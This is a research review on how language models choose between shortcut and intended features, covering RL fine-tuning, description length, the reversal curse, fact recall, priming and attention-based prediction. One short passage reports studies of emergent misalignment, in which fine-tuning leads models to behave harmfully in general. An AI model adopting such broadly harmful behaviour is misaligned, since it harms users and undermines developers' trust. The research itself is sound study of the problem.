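Fine-tuning on labelled examples trains the model to give the labelled answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and training makes those with high scores, called rewards, more likely. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) applied the same test to reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*.

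They gave GPT-2 the beginnings of film reviews, each with a short prefix that contained the features. The model earned a high reward for positive text when the target feature was present and for negative text when it was absent. A second language model judged how positive the text was. Four of the tasks show the pattern:

| Target feature | Spurious feature | Ratio | s-only rate needed for high reward on s-only prompts |
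|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Starts with a dash | 0.19 | 50% |
| Rating of at least 6 out of 10 | Word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Starts with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Starts with a dash | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | 0% |

The first and last tasks use the same two features with their roles swapped. GPT-2 used the dash without any counter-evidence when it was the target, but half of the training prompts had to contradict the dash when it was the shortcut.

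A model can stop following a shortcut without learning the intended rule. Even with that 50%, the model may not have learned to count spaces. At high s-only rates in this task, its reward on "both" prompts fell sharply. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text every time, which would earn a high reward on s-only prompts without using the target feature. On t-only prompts, which never appeared in training, more counter-evidence helped in the rating task but not reliably in most others.

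Cruz and colleagues also left out runs in which the model failed to earn a high reward on "neither" prompts, so their results cover only training that worked reasonably well. They found a similar relation in a second set of tasks about toxic text. It also held for a larger version of GPT-2, although they had measured the description lengths only on the smaller one. If this holds more widely, measurements that take little compute on a small model could give some indication of what a larger model of the same family will learn.

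More recent evidence on reinforcement learning is less direct. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a model trained briefly on mathematics problems mostly learned to present its answers readably. The internal features that grew stronger as reward increased responded mainly to formatting, such as paragraph breaks, headings and the boundaries between reasoning steps. One that responded to paragraph breaks had a correlation of 0.93 with reward. This is consistent with training using easy features first, but the experiment did not compare the description lengths of the formatting features with those of harder features.

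### Probing as a measure of inductive bias

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when several fit the training data. If extractability predicts which feature a model will adopt, then probes measure part of the inductive bias the model gained from pretraining. Immer and colleagues (2022) based a Bayesian probing method on this idea.

Suppose H stands for the hidden states, y for the labels and θ for the weights of a probe. Before any training, a prior distribution p(θ) says how plausible each setting of those weights is. The evidence is the probability of the labels averaged over all settings:

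evidence = p(y | H) = ∫ p(y | H, θ) p(θ) dθ

If probe settings that make up 1/1,024 of the prior predict every label with certainty, and all others give the labels zero probability, the evidence is 1/1,024. A perfect probe exists, but finding it takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information. The evidence is much higher for hidden states from which many different settings predict the labels well. Immer and colleagues compute the maximum evidence over a chosen class of probes, such as linear probes, and use it to measure how well the hidden states suit a task.

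Evidence is closely related to description length. The probability of a whole list of labels equals the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms gives:

−log₂ p(y | H) = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, H)

This is the online code with one label per block, except that each prediction averages over all plausible probes instead of using one trained probe. In both cases, hidden states score well if a probe needs only a few labels before it can predict the rest.

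*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that a single number of this kind cannot test competing explanations of where an inductive bias comes from, such as the pretraining data or the way the algorithm adjusts the weights. A high score for one feature also does not show that fine-tuning will adopt it, since a competing feature may score higher. Vafa and colleagues avoided part of this problem by fine-tuning the model on small datasets and observing how it extrapolated.

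### How the amount of data changes the choice

Relative extractability says which feature is easier, but not how much data would make the harder one worthwhile. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a formula for this. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the data, which consists of a rule for predicting the labels and the corrections that the rule still needs. For N training examples, the expected cost of a rule p is:

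cost(p) = L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label needed to encode the labels using the rule instead of the true label probabilities. The formula leaves out the bits needed even with the true probabilities, because their number is the same for every rule. The theory predicts that a network will learn the rule for which the formula gives the lowest value.

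Take an invented example in which a shortcut costs 100 bits to describe and 0.2 excess bits per label, while the intended rule costs 500 bits and 0.05 excess bits. Their costs are equal when:

100 + 0.2N = 500 + 0.05N

N = 400 / 0.15 ≈ 2,667

With fewer than about 2,667 examples, the shortcut has a lower total penalty than the intended rule. With more, the shortcut's errors add so much to its penalty that the intended rule has the lower total. In this regime, collecting more data makes the model more robust.

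More data can also have the opposite effect and favour an unintended rule. Training data often come from several sources, such as different hospitals, and each source may leave traces that help to predict the label there but not elsewhere. Suppose a third rule uses all these traces and takes 5,000 bits to describe, but has no excess bits on the training data. The intended rule's total is 500 + 0.05N bits for N examples, so the third rule has the lower total above 90,000 examples.

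| Training examples | Shortcut | Intended rule | Rule using traces of the source | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 550 | 5,000 | Shortcut |
| 10,000 | 2,100 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Intended rule |
| 100,000 | 20,100 | 5,500 | 5,000 | Rule using traces |

Here the model favours the intended rule only with between about 2,667 and 90,000 examples. With more, accuracy on in-distribution data keeps improving, but the model may fail on data from a new source.

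Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, with networks that had no pretraining. The task was to decide whether a digit was below or above 5. The shape of the digit was the intended feature, its colour was a simple shortcut, and a pattern of pixels at the edge served as a more complex trace of the source. To estimate L(p) for each feature, they shuffled all the others so that a network could learn only that one, and then added up its excess loss on new examples as it learned:

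L(p) ≈ Σᵢ [−log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ) + log₂ p_N(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here pᵢ is the network trained on the examples before the i-th, and p_N is the final network. A rule is therefore simple if the network learns it quickly. They estimated each label's contribution from the loss on held-out images.

They then varied how reliable the features were and how many edge patterns the network had to memorise. The predicted and observed amounts of data at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976. Networks showed both regimes, relying more on the digit's shape as data increased and then, when the edge patterns were informative, relying less on it as they started using those patterns. The theory predicts an abrupt switch, but the networks changed gradually, probably because a network can use two features at once.

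Applied to fine-tuning, the formula accounts for both parts of the hypothesis that Lovering and colleagues tested. Counterexamples raise the shortcut's excess bits per label. In the invented example, an increase from 0.2 to 0.45 would move the crossover from 2,667 examples down to 1,000. Pretraining can shorten the description of the intended rule, as Marty and colleagues suggest. Shortening it from 500 bits to 200 would alone move the crossover to about 667 examples. If the two features always occur together in the training data, their excess bits per label are equal, so the one with the shorter description wins however large the dataset is.

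No one has tested any of this directly in language yet. The method needs a list of candidate features that researchers can shuffle independently, which is easy with coloured digits and hard with sentences. Marty and colleagues also note that real tasks have many partly useful features that interact, so there may be no single dominant feature to predict.

### Interventions in larger language models

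Lovering and colleagues stress that they did not show that extractability causes a model to adopt a feature. A third factor, such as how often a feature was useful in pretraining, might affect both. They suggest changing a feature's extractability with additional training before fine-tuning and checking whether this changes which feature the model adopts.

A related experiment makes a feature unavailable. Casademunt et al. (2025), in *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, find directions in the hidden states that correspond to an unwanted concept and remove them throughout fine-tuning. For a single direction v of length 1, the operation on a hidden state h is:

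h′ = h − (h · v)v

The rest of the model then receives no information along v, so it has to learn a solution without it. In a task with a spurious correlation between gender and the label, the method eliminated the model's reliance on gender. In another task, the model had to learn which of two multiple-choice questions in each prompt to answer, and the method succeeded in 10 of 16 versions.

A later paper on the method, *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, reports that it reduces reliance on spurious cues even when they are present in all of the fine-tuning data, so counterexamples cannot explain the reduction. The experiments are good evidence that the availability of a concept affects which rule a language model learns. But they remove concepts altogether, so they do not show whether a moderate change in MDL(s)/MDL(t) would have a proportionate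 effect.

No one appears to have measured the ratio itself on a current large model, but related ideas have been useful there. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that behaving harmfully in general is a more stable and efficient solution for a model than doing so only on the topic of its training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's hidden states before such training to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

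Developers can also try to counteract the preference for easy features without identifying those features. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) trains a small model for about a third of one pass through the data and records how quickly the loss falls on each example. Examples that remain difficult probably lack an easy feature, so the main model is trained on them more often. This lowered validation loss, but that is only indirect evidence about out-of-distribution behaviour, because a shortcut may work as well on the validation data as on the training data.

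### Debiasing can make a shortcut easier to extract

Extractability before fine-tuning helps to predict which feature a model will adopt. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* that extractability after fine-tuning can be a misleading sign of which feature the model did adopt.

They examined BERTs trained with methods that discourage shortcuts. These methods use a second, weaker model that learns mainly the shortcut, and focus the main model's training on examples the weaker one gets wrong. In one version, each example's loss is multiplied by a weight of (1 − p_b)^γ, where p_b is the weaker model's probability for the correct label and γ sets the strength of the debiasing. With γ = 2, the weight is 0.01 if the weaker model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 0.81 if it gives 0.1.

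Mendelson and Belinkov then trained linear probes on the fixed hidden states to detect whether all the words of the hypothesis occurred in the premise. They report compression, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe divided by the number needed with one. Higher compression means the shortcut is easier to extract.

Debiasing models trained on MNLI made lexical overlap easier to extract from their representations, even though the models relied on it less. Compression, which is higher when a feature is easier to extract, was 1.9 in the pretrained BERT, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and between 3.6 and 4.9 after debiasing. Increasing γ from 1 to 4 also made overlap easier to extract. On the HANS pairs where overlap is misleading, the debiased models' accuracy was between 53.2% and 75.3%, compared with 38.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

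The correlation between compression and improvement on out-of-distribution data was positive in six of seven combinations of shortcut and dataset, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76. It was −0.26 in the seventh, a shortcut about negation on MNLI. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models, and some models in the other combinations did not fit the trend either. For example, on SNLI, an older dataset similar to MNLI, two debiased models had lower compression for overlap than the ordinary model but still did better on HANS.

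One possible explanation is that a model needs to detect lexical overlap to treat those pairs with more care. The experiment does not test this, and it measures the shortcut's extractability without comparing it with that of a target feature. Mendelson and Belinkov also probed nine general linguistic properties, such as tense and subject number, and debiasing had little effect on them. But someone using compression to find the MNLI models most dependent on lexical overlap would have picked the debiased ones, which depended on it less.

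## Why a model fails to use what it has stored

The debiased BERTs contained easily readable information about word overlap but made little use of it. This is desirable when the information is a shortcut, but models also fail to use facts they have learned. A model may recite a biography but be unable to answer questions about it, or name an actor's mother but fail to name the actor when asked for that woman's son. Researchers have traced several such failures to the training data. Some explanations only fit failures that were already known, while others also predicted what would fix them.

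### Facts a model can recite but not answer

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. In the simplest dataset, each person had one six-sentence biography, which gave the details in that order and named the person only in the first sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a small GPT-2-style transformer from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the other half.

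The model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates (33%), which came directly after the name in every biography. A model more than five times larger also failed, even after training on each biography 1,350 times.

By the time the model reaches Anya's employer in her biography, it has seen her name, birth date, birth city, university and field of study. It can learn that this combination leads to "Meta Platforms" without linking the employer to her name alone, which explains why it fails when the question gives only her name. Linear probes on the last layer's hidden states support this explanation. They identified the employer about 2% of the time at earlier points in the biography and almost always at the word just before the employer.

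Allen-Zhu and Li then gave each person five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order. Now the name was the only thing that reliably came before the employer. A probe could read the employer with 99.9% accuracy before the text had given any details, and the model answered 96.6% of the test questions correctly. It answered 41% correctly when the five biographies differed only in wording, and 70% when they differed only in sentence order. The accuracy of a second probe, which used hidden states computed from the name alone, closely tracked the model's accuracy on the questions across the datasets.

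The explanation also held in new cases. In one dataset, the university always came shortly before the field of study, and the probe read the field of study much better once the text had mentioned the university. In a BERT-like model, the name-only probe again tracked the model's answers. That model did well on birth dates but badly on birth cities. It could fill in a hidden "Bellevue" from the "WA" next to it, without linking the city to the person.

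Varied text about some people also helps a model answer questions about others. When Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each to the training data, and fine-tuned only on questions about these people, accuracy on people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports a related effect in two small models, where the forms of request practised earlier determined which forms could later retrieve a new fact. This may be why models trained on web text can answer questions about people the text rarely mentions.

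Much larger models still fail to recall some of what they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the preceding text of the article, and as known if the model could correctly answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but when they answered directly, about a quarter to a third of all the facts did not count as known. With step-by-step reasoning, 11% to 12% still did not. The wording of the questions made no significant difference. The failures were concentrated among rare facts and reverse questions.

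Reasoning can help a model recall a fact even when the fact needs no inference. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found two reasons. The extra tokens let the model do more computation, whatever their content, and writing down related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. But if the model invents those related facts, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

### Facts learned in one direction

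In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each. For some celebrities the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For others the description came first. They then gave GPT-3 descriptions and asked for the names. It was right 96.7% of the time when the description had come first in training. When the name had come first, it was right 0% of the time, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the dataset.

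Paraphrases did not help here, because they all kept the same order. GPT-3's failure was also specific to facts learned in training, since models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. GPT-4 could name a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents' names, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proved that a one-layer transformer must fail in this way under certain assumptions. The model's weights act roughly like a table of scores, with a row for each name a question might contain and a column for each possible answer. The usual training algorithm tends towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) among those that fit the training data. This norm tends to be small when the rows are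 similar.

A simplified example has one couple, Alice and Bob, and a model that has learned only that Alice's husband is Bob. Row 1 is for questions about Alice and row 2 for questions about Bob. Column 1 scores the answer "Alice" and column 2 the answer "Bob". The unknown x is the score that leads from Bob back to Alice:

Row 1: 0, 1. Row 2: x, 0. Nuclear norm = 1 + |x|

The norm is smallest when x = 0, so the model learns nothing about the reverse. Ma and colleagues then add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about the marriage but turn both zeros into ones:

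Row 1: 1, 1. Row 2: x, 1. Nuclear norm = √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|)

This is about 2.24 for x = 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 at x = 1, so the simplest table now includes the reverse fact. The example leaves out the words for the relations. The full proof represents "husband" and "wife" as exactly opposite vectors, which is at best roughly true of a real model.

The theory predicted a fix that worked outside the one-layer setting. With the added sentences, a pretrained billion-parameter model answered up to 50% of reversed questions about real relations, compared with almost none before.

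Training on reversed text also helps models reverse facts, as Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, but it may just teach the model the reversed version as a second fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied models that learn by filling in hidden words. It found that these models could reverse a fact only if training had also made them predict the name that the fact starts with. Probes suggested that the models store the two directions as separate entries.

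A milder form of the problem persists in recent models. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, 12 of the 13 models recalled fewer stored facts in reverse. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones, and reasoning reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. When the questions were multiple-choice, reverse ones were no harder than direct ones, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions. But a model that sees the candidate answers can recall what it knows about each one and look for a match, which requires only the forward direction. The facts may also appear in both orders in the pretraining data, so these tests are less strict than the one with invented celebrities.

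### Two facts in one step

"Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together imply that Barack's wife was born in 1964. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer can combine two facts like this without writing down the intermediate step. They trained an eight-layer model from scratch on a random network of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The training data included every fact on its own and many two-step combinations, but 5% of the facts appeared in none of the combinations.

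The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but by then it answered at most 9.2% of new combinations of the other facts correctly. After roughly 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. Accuracy on combinations of the reserved 5% of facts stayed at zero even after two million steps. But when the task was to compare two entities, for example by age, the same kind of model learned to use facts that had never appeared in a comparison.

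Wang and colleagues explained the difference by examining the model's hidden states with the logit lens and causal tracing. The logit lens passes an intermediate hidden state through the model's output layer to see which token scores highest. Causal tracing replaces a hidden state with one from a run on a slightly different input and measures how often this changes the prediction.

In the combination task, the lower layers look up Barack's wife, and by layer 5 the hidden state favours "Michelle". The upper layers then look up when Michelle was born. They need their own copy of that fact, which they learn only if it was the second step in some training example. For the reserved facts, the model still found the right intermediate entity, but its upper layers had stored nothing about it. In the comparison task, the lower layers look up both ages at once and the upper layers only compare them,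 so one copy of each fact is enough.

If this is right, making the lower and upper layers share weights should help, because both would then store the same facts. Wang and colleagues tried this, and performance on the reserved facts improved. But shared weights are not always enough. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested a looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly. The model answered almost no questions whose intermediate entity was missing from the two-step training examples.

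Zhang and Chen then designed looped models that turn the intermediate entity back into an ordinary token vector before the second pass. Two of the three versions answered these questions almost perfectly. This suggests that the layers need the result of the first step in a form they can use, as well as access to the second fact. But this success depended on training the models to predict only the answers. When one model was trained to predict every token, as language models normally are, its accuracy on these questions rose and then fell, although it could still recall both facts separately.

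Ordinary pretraining does little to solve the problem at moderate scale. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, then asked for a birth year that could only be found by combining two of these facts. Even after pretraining on a trillion tokens, only transformers with eight billion weights reached about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With 500 tokens of background text, most of this advantage disappeared. All the facts were in the prompt, so missing copies in the upper layers cannot explain this failure.

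Neither of these 2026 studies tested a leading commercial model. Models can also avoid the difficulty by writing down the intermediate answer, which splits the question into two simple ones.

### Rare facts and linear encoding

The results on biographies suggest that a fact is easier to use when a simple probe can read it from the hidden state of the name. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied when pretraining produces this kind of encoding for real relations, such as a country's capital or a musician's instrument.

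For a prompt like "Miles Davis plays the", s is the hidden state of "Miles Davis" at a middle layer and o is the final hidden state from which the model predicts "trumpet". The model computes o from s through many non-linear steps, written F(s). The method, which Hernandez and colleagues developed, replaces them with one linear map:

o ≈ Ws + b, where W = mean of ∂F/∂s and b = mean of [F(s) − (∂F/∂s)s]

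Here ∂F/∂s measures how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. Merullo and colleagues averaged over eight examples per relation and multiplied W by a scaling factor, because the averages underestimate the slope. If the same map also works for other musicians, the relation has a linear encoding.

They tested the maps for faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is the share of cases in which the map and the full model predict the same token. To measure causality, they used the map to edit hidden states, for example changing that of "Miles Davis" so that the model should answer "guitar", and counted how often the model gave the intended answer. They preferred causality because a poorly trained model can score high on faithfulness by predicting the same word every time.

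Causality correlated at 0.82 with how often the two terms of a fact occurred together in pretraining. A relation's causality was usually above 0.9 once its pairs had occurred together often enough on average, whether this happened early or late in training. The threshold was about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. These figures come from about two dozen relations in three models, so they may not hold for other relations or models.

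Merullo and colleagues also used the link in reverse, to estimate word frequencies in training data that they treated as unknown. They fitted a regression on one model, using measures such as faithfulness and causality, and applied it to another model with different pretraining data. The table shows how often the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count.

| Predictor | Answer, tested on GPT-J | Answer, tested on OLMo-7B | Pair, tested on GPT-J | Pair, tested on OLMo-7B |
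|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures of linear encoding | 65% | 49% | 76% | 68% |
| The model's probabilities for the answers | 42% | 41% | 66% | 60% |
| Always naming the average frequency | 31% | 41% | 57% | 67% |

"Answer" means the frequency of a term such as "trumpet", and "pair" means how often both terms occur together. The link therefore carries over to an unseen model, but the estimates are rough. For pairs in OLMo-7B, they were hardly better than the average. They can also depend heavily on which fact supplies the measurements. "Princess Diana" occurred 27,094 times in GPT-J's data. The regression estimated 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother, but only 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's mother.

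A model can answer correctly about a relation without encoding it linearly. Given a few examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but causality, a measure of linear encoding, was only 44%. Each star and its constellation had appeared together about 21 times on average in the training data.

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested whether the difference matters when a model learns something new. They took a relation the model already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then fine-tuned the model on the labels of some places, such as "crab" for Paris, without revealing the rule, and asked it about others, such as Munich. A model that uses its knowledge of continents should answer "crab" for Munich.

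Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how well a linear probe could read the original answers. Across 70 relations, the probe's success correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with accuracy on new places or other subjects, in each of 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights. The model's recall of the original relation correlated with that accuracy at only 0.63 to 0.74. They fixed the probe's main settings in advance and did not fit it on the test subjects. The idea from the synthetic biographies thus predicted results for real facts in recent models. But they did not vary how linear an encoding was, so the experiment does not show that linearity causes the better generalisation.

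Frequency does not explain this result, because the correlations were still between 0.85 and 0.91 when Mehri and Schütze controlled for how often the subjects appeared in a large pretraining dataset. Linear encoding also has predictors other than frequency. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) presents a measure that predicts which relations have faithful linear maps in seven models, even after controlling for the frequency of the answers' tokens.

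Large models are still weak on rare facts, often because they cannot recall facts they have stored. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts they took from the most viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least viewed. These results fit the link between frequency and linear encoding, but page views are a rough proxy for frequency in the training data, and the study did not measure hidden states.

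### New facts that spread too far

After learning a new fact, a model can also apply it where it does not belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained a model on a text about hurricanes that associates joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards, the model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

They call this priming and measured it with 1,320 texts, which ranged from true statements to randomly ordered words. Each text contained one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "Guatemala" or "electrician", with 110 texts per keyword. In each experiment, they slipped one text into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of otherwise ordinary training. They then tested the model on prompts about the same general theme, such as "The color of sand typically is". The priming score is:

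S = mean over prompts of P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt)

If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.01% to 2% on one prompt, that prompt contributes 200.

The probability the model gave the keyword in its original text predicted priming better than the seven other simple measurements taken before learning. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and little priming when it was higher. The pattern appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama, and three exposures to a text were enough to produce it, even with 20 batches between them. Many texts shared each keyword, so the rarity of some words does not fully explain the relationship.

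Sun and colleagues tested whether the keyword's low probability causes priming by rewriting 48 of the texts that primed most. The new versions introduced intermediate ideas to make the keyword less surprising. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, while the models still learned the original text. Choosing the most extreme texts probably exaggerates the reduction, because extreme scores tend to be less extreme when measured again. But two other ways of adding to the training text reduced priming less, which supports the idea that the keyword's probability matters.

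It is still unknown why a word's probability before training predicts priming. Learning an improbable word requires a larger change in its probability, which might also affect other contexts. Priming rose with how well the model had learned the text in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma. Discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes cut priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96% and left learning mostly intact, but Sun and colleagues cannot explain why. They can predict priming and have two methods that reduce it, but they have not explained what happens in the hidden states. Their models date from 2023 and 2024, so it is also uncertain how readily current models spread new facts.

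Other side effects of learning may need different predictors. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) examined models as they learned the identifiers of biological terms. Signs of knowledge before fine-tuning helped to predict which new terms a model would get right. Among the terms it already knew, the model more quickly forgot those missing from the fine-tuning data. Neither signs of knowledge before fine-tuning nor the terms' frequency predicted how quickly it forgot them.

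## Predicting a model's rule from its attention patterns

Allen-Zhu and Li could use the training biographies to explain why some models answered questions about people and others did not. Training data can't explain differences between models trained on the same data, such as the 100 BERTs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues looked for such differences in the attention patterns of their 270 transformers.

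### Two rules for parentheses

Let o(j) be the number of opening parentheses among the first j symbols of a string, and c(j) the number of closing ones. For a string of n symbols, the counting and nesting rules are then:

Counting rule: true if o(n) = c(n)

Nesting rule: true if o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

Every string that passes the nesting rule also passes the counting rule, so the two can disagree in only one way.

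| String | o(j) − c(j) after each symbol | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | ID |
|)) | 1, 0, −1, −2 | False | False | ID |
|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | OOD |

Li and colleagues generated 200,000 training strings of up to 40 symbols, half of them labelled true, and trained each model for five passes through them. They trained 90 transformers with one layer, 90 with two and 90 with three, varying the number of heads, the weight decay, the starting weights and the order of the data. The largest had only about 153,000 weights. In the most extreme cases, changing only the starting weights or only the data order shifted out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

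OOD accuracy here means agreement with the nesting rule, which rejects every OOD string. A model that answered "false" to anything unfamiliar would also score 100%, so this accuracy can't distinguish it from a model that checks the nesting.

### Leftover circuits

The number of layers strongly affected which rule a model followed. Of the models that followed the counting rule exactly, 61 had one layer and five had three. All the models that agreed with the nesting rule at least 90% of the time had two or three layers, and only three models agreed with it on every string.

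A third cluster of 18 models accepted an OOD string if it began with "(" and rejected it if it began with ")". About 55% of the OOD strings begin with ")", so these models had an OOD accuracy of about 55%. The same rule would do badly on ID strings, which these models almost always classified correctly. They must therefore also contain a better method that works on ID strings but is overridden by the first-symbol rule on OOD strings.

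Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule comes from a leftover circuit, a part of the network whose computation was useful early in training but later became unnecessary. Most one-layer models seemed to go through a first-symbol phase. All 18 models that ended up in the cluster had one layer and no weight decay, while all 60 one-layer models with weight decay ended up counting. This fits the explanation, since weight decay tends to remove weights that no longer help reduce the loss. Without it, a leftover circuit can persist because it does no harm on ID strings. But Li and colleagues saved only five checkpoints per model, and the circuit itself remains hypothetical.

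### Heads that track the nesting

The model classifies a string when it reaches a marker at the end. Let a(j) be the weight that an attention head gives to symbol j at that point, and call symbol j a violation if more parentheses have closed than opened by then. A head tracks violations in a string if, for some threshold t > 0, one of these conditions holds for every j:

a(j) ≥ t exactly when o(j) < c(j)

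a(j) ≥ t exactly when o(j) ≥ c(j)

Under the first condition, every violation gets more attention than any symbol that isn't a violation, and under the second, every violation gets less. For example, the last two symbols in "()))" are violations. Hypothetical attention weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.4 on the four symbols would meet the first condition with t = 0.3, with the remaining attention on the start and end markers. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it tracks violations in at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other symbols. A model that only counts doesn't have to locate the violations, so a hierarchical head suggests that the model checks the nesting.

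Nearly all of these heads were either violation-detecting or sign-matching. Violation-detecting heads always favour violations. Sign-matching heads favour violations if the last symbol is a violation, and non-violations otherwise. In "())(((", for example, only the third symbol is a violation, so a sign-matching head favours all the others. Of the models with hierarchical heads on ID strings, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% only the violation-detecting type and 8% both.

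Li and colleagues then predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule if it had a hierarchical head on ID strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head agreed with the nesting rule on more than half of the OOD strings. But only 68% of the models that agreed this often had such a head. A hierarchical head is therefore strong evidence that a model follows the nesting rule, but the lack of one is weaker evidence against it, because a transformer does not need this particular pattern. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) shows that many attention patterns can handle nested brackets, including some that do not resemble the standard method of keeping a stack of open brackets.

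The attention-based predictor, which tests for a hierarchical head, had an AUC-ROC of 0.85 on randomly held-out models and 0.73 on models with unseen settings. A random forest, a standard statistical classifier, did slightly better, with 0.88 and 0.75. It used 15 numbers, such as the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, none of which was based on violations. Interpreting the heads therefore did not make the predictions more accurate, but the resulting test needs no fitting, whereas the random forest has to be trained on models whose OOD behaviour is already known.

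### Forming questions

The second test used 79 transformers with six layers and about 19 million weights, which differed essentially only in their random seeds. They had learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, while the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. In the training questions, the first auxiliary is also the main clause's auxiliary, so both rules give the same result. For the OOD sentence "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

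All 79 models were perfect on ID sentences. Li and colleagues looked for a head in the first three layers that, just before the question starts, puts more than 0.2 of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of ID sentences. They found one in 59 models. Of these, 76% mostly followed the hierarchical rule on OOD sentences, and 85% of all the models that did so had such a head. These figures imply that 45 of the 59 models with the head mostly followed the hierarchical rule, compared with 8 of the 20 without it. The AUC-ROC on held-out models was 0.76, which is useful but far from decisive.

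It is less obvious here why the attention pattern should predict the model's rule. The main auxiliary is always the first one in ID sentences, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would pass the same test. Only the comparison across many models shows that those with a head that passes the test tend to follow the hierarchical rule.

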